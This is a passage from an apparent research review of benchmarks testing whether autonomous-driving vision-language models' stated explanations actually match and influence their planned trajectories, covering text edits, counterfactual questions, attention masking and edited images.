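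ORION's stated intentions generally agreed with its driving better than Alpamayo-1.5's did, but the text affected its plan through something other than meaning. When the researchers inserted an explanation that made ORION brake and then shuffled the words, the effect fell only from 0.437 metres to 0.429. Replacing the explanation with repetitions of the word "depicts" nearly doubled the effect.

### Does the vehicle go the way the model states?

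Manalu and colleagues also compared the models' explanations with their planned paths in unedited scenes. For each explanation that committed to left or right, they checked whether the planned path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 cases on DriveLM and 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched in only 71 of 155 cases and Alpamayo 1's in 59 of 121, about the rate expected by chance.

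The end point may be a poor measure of the manoeuvres that the Alpamayo models describe, so this result may be less damning than it looks. Most of the examples that Manalu and colleagues quote are nudges, which are temporary. A vehicle could nudge right around a truck and return to the centre of its lane by the end of a 6.4-second plan. If the road bends left, the path will end on the left even if the vehicle passes the truck on the right.

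Yu and colleagues faced this problem when they built an automatic check for mismatches. A language model that saw only the raw waypoints could mistake an ordinary bend for a lane change. Giving four such judges the vehicle's position relative to the lane raised their F1 scores from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82. Applying the same correction to the 84 cases where Alpamayo-1.5 seemed to contradict itself would show how many were real contradictions.

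AutoVLA's high score may be inflated by the driving instruction the model also receives, since an instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" and a path to the left. On DriveLM, its left and right paths ended a median of about 7 metres apart, which suggests turns rather than small steering adjustments. The text edits support this reading, since AutoVLA's plan depended little on what its explanation stated. Agreement between words and driving is therefore weak evidence that the words control the driving.

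### Counterfactuals posed in words

Chembu and colleagues used CausalDriveBench to ask models about hypothetical changes to recorded scenes, without editing the scenes. Ten driving VLAs and three general-purpose vision-language models answered 7,285 questions about active, dormant and distractor objects. A typical question is whether the vehicle would still have gone ahead if the light had been red.

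The best model, the general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% expected from guessing. Four models did worse than guessing, including Alpamayo-1.5 at 36.9%. Formatting problems may explain some of the low scores, because answers the software couldn't read counted as wrong. ORION got none of the multiple-choice questions right, which Chembu and colleagues attribute to this problem.

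Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions was almost uncorrelated with trajectory error in the original scenes (−0.1). With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.62 to 0.48, so a moderate relationship remains possible. The correlation also compares different models, so it can't show whether one model's answer and plan agree in a particular scene.

In a more direct test, the models had to plan for 1,000 of the hypothetical situations. ORION kept essentially the same plan in 98.7% of them, RecogDrive in 89.0% and SimLingo in 80.4%. Others changed their plans far too much. WiseAD did best, changing its plan sensibly in 48.7% of its cases.

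In all these tests the images stayed the same. When the question is about a hypothetical red light, the cameras still show a green one, so a model that keeps driving may be giving priority to the cameras. In a real vehicle that could be the safer choice. Failing the test shows that a model doesn't plan for a situation described in words, but only an edited image can test whether it would drive through a red light it could see.

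### The green-light masking probe

Chembu and colleagues also investigated why the plans ignored the explanations. In one scene of the vehicle accelerating through a green light, they blocked four models' attention to the images, the past motion or the explanation. When the models could still attend to the explanation, the researchers replaced it with five others that called for caution, emergency braking, acceleration, a left turn or a right turn.

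When the images were available, Alpamayo-1.5 and OpenREAD, another driving model, each produced nearly the same plan for all five explanations. OpenREAD's plans began to differ once the images were hidden, and differed more when its past motion was hidden too. Alpamayo-1.5's plans did not differ in any version of the test. The two general-purpose models also ignored the new explanations, and produced meaningless trajectories without the images.

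Chembu and colleagues infer that the explanation is decorative and that current driving VLAs produce it alongside the plan. For Alpamayo-1.5, this conflicts with the text edits by Manalu and colleagues and the inserted explanations in *VLADriveBench*, both of which changed its plan. The green light and the vehicle's acceleration could explain why words made no difference when the model had such strong evidence for driving on, but not why the plans still matched when both the images and the past motion were hidden and the model had little except the explanation to go on.

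A technical fault may also have kept the new text from reaching the trajectory module, much as a faster attention routine once bypassed the changes that Prasad and colleagues made. Inserting the model's own explanation can't detect this, since the plan should stay the same whether or not the insertion works. A better check is to insert text about a pedestrian when the road is empty, which *VLADriveBench* found makes the plan shorter. Until someone repeats the probe with this check and many more scenes, the larger experiments are better evidence about Alpamayo-1.5.

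### Editing the evidence that an explanation cites

*EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) tests models that answer questions about images. The model answers a question and explains its answer. A language model picks out the visual evidence cited in the explanation, an image editor alters that evidence in the image, and software checks that the change is mostly confined to the right place. The model then answers again, and another language model judges whether the new answer and explanation both fit the edited image. In one driving scene, the edits turned a red light green and then replaced a car in the junction with a bicycle.

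An earlier version, *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025), required the output to change predictably whenever an edit altered evidence that the explanation described as decisive. The newer version allows for redundant cues. The answer may stay the same if other evidence still supports it, but the explanation must no longer cite the removed evidence.

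The benchmark has 300 items, including 80 driving questions from DriveLM. On the driving questions, six general-purpose models gave a consistent answer and explanation after 47% to 65% of edits. This is much worse than in the removal test by Manalu and colleagues, where the explanations always dropped the missing object. Changing an object's colour or type may be harder to notice than removing it, and the models and scoring also differed. None of the six models planned a trajectory, so the benchmark tests only their written answers and explanations.

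Ding and colleagues also tried training on edited images. They took 48 driving images, changed the number of wheel axles on a vehicle, and asked Qwen3-VL-8B to count the axles. Before training, it was right on 69.0% of the originals but only 34.5% of the edited versions. In the held-out examples shown in the paper, its attention maps became more concentrated around the axles during training.

This is weak evidence that training on edited images makes attention more local. Ding and colleagues judged the maps by eye and did not measure how local they were. They also squared the values and removed the lowest quarter before displaying the maps, which makes any map look sharper. They report no comparison with a model trained only on unedited images, so practice at counting axles could have had the same effect. The maps were already more concentrated on the edited images before any training.

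Ding and colleagues call the study preliminary and did not test whether the trained model's explanations became more faithful. To find out, they could train one copy on edited images and another on the same number of ordinary ones, then measure each copy's share of attention on the axles in new scenes. Removing an axle from those scenes would show whether the copy that attends more to the axles also counts them more accurately.
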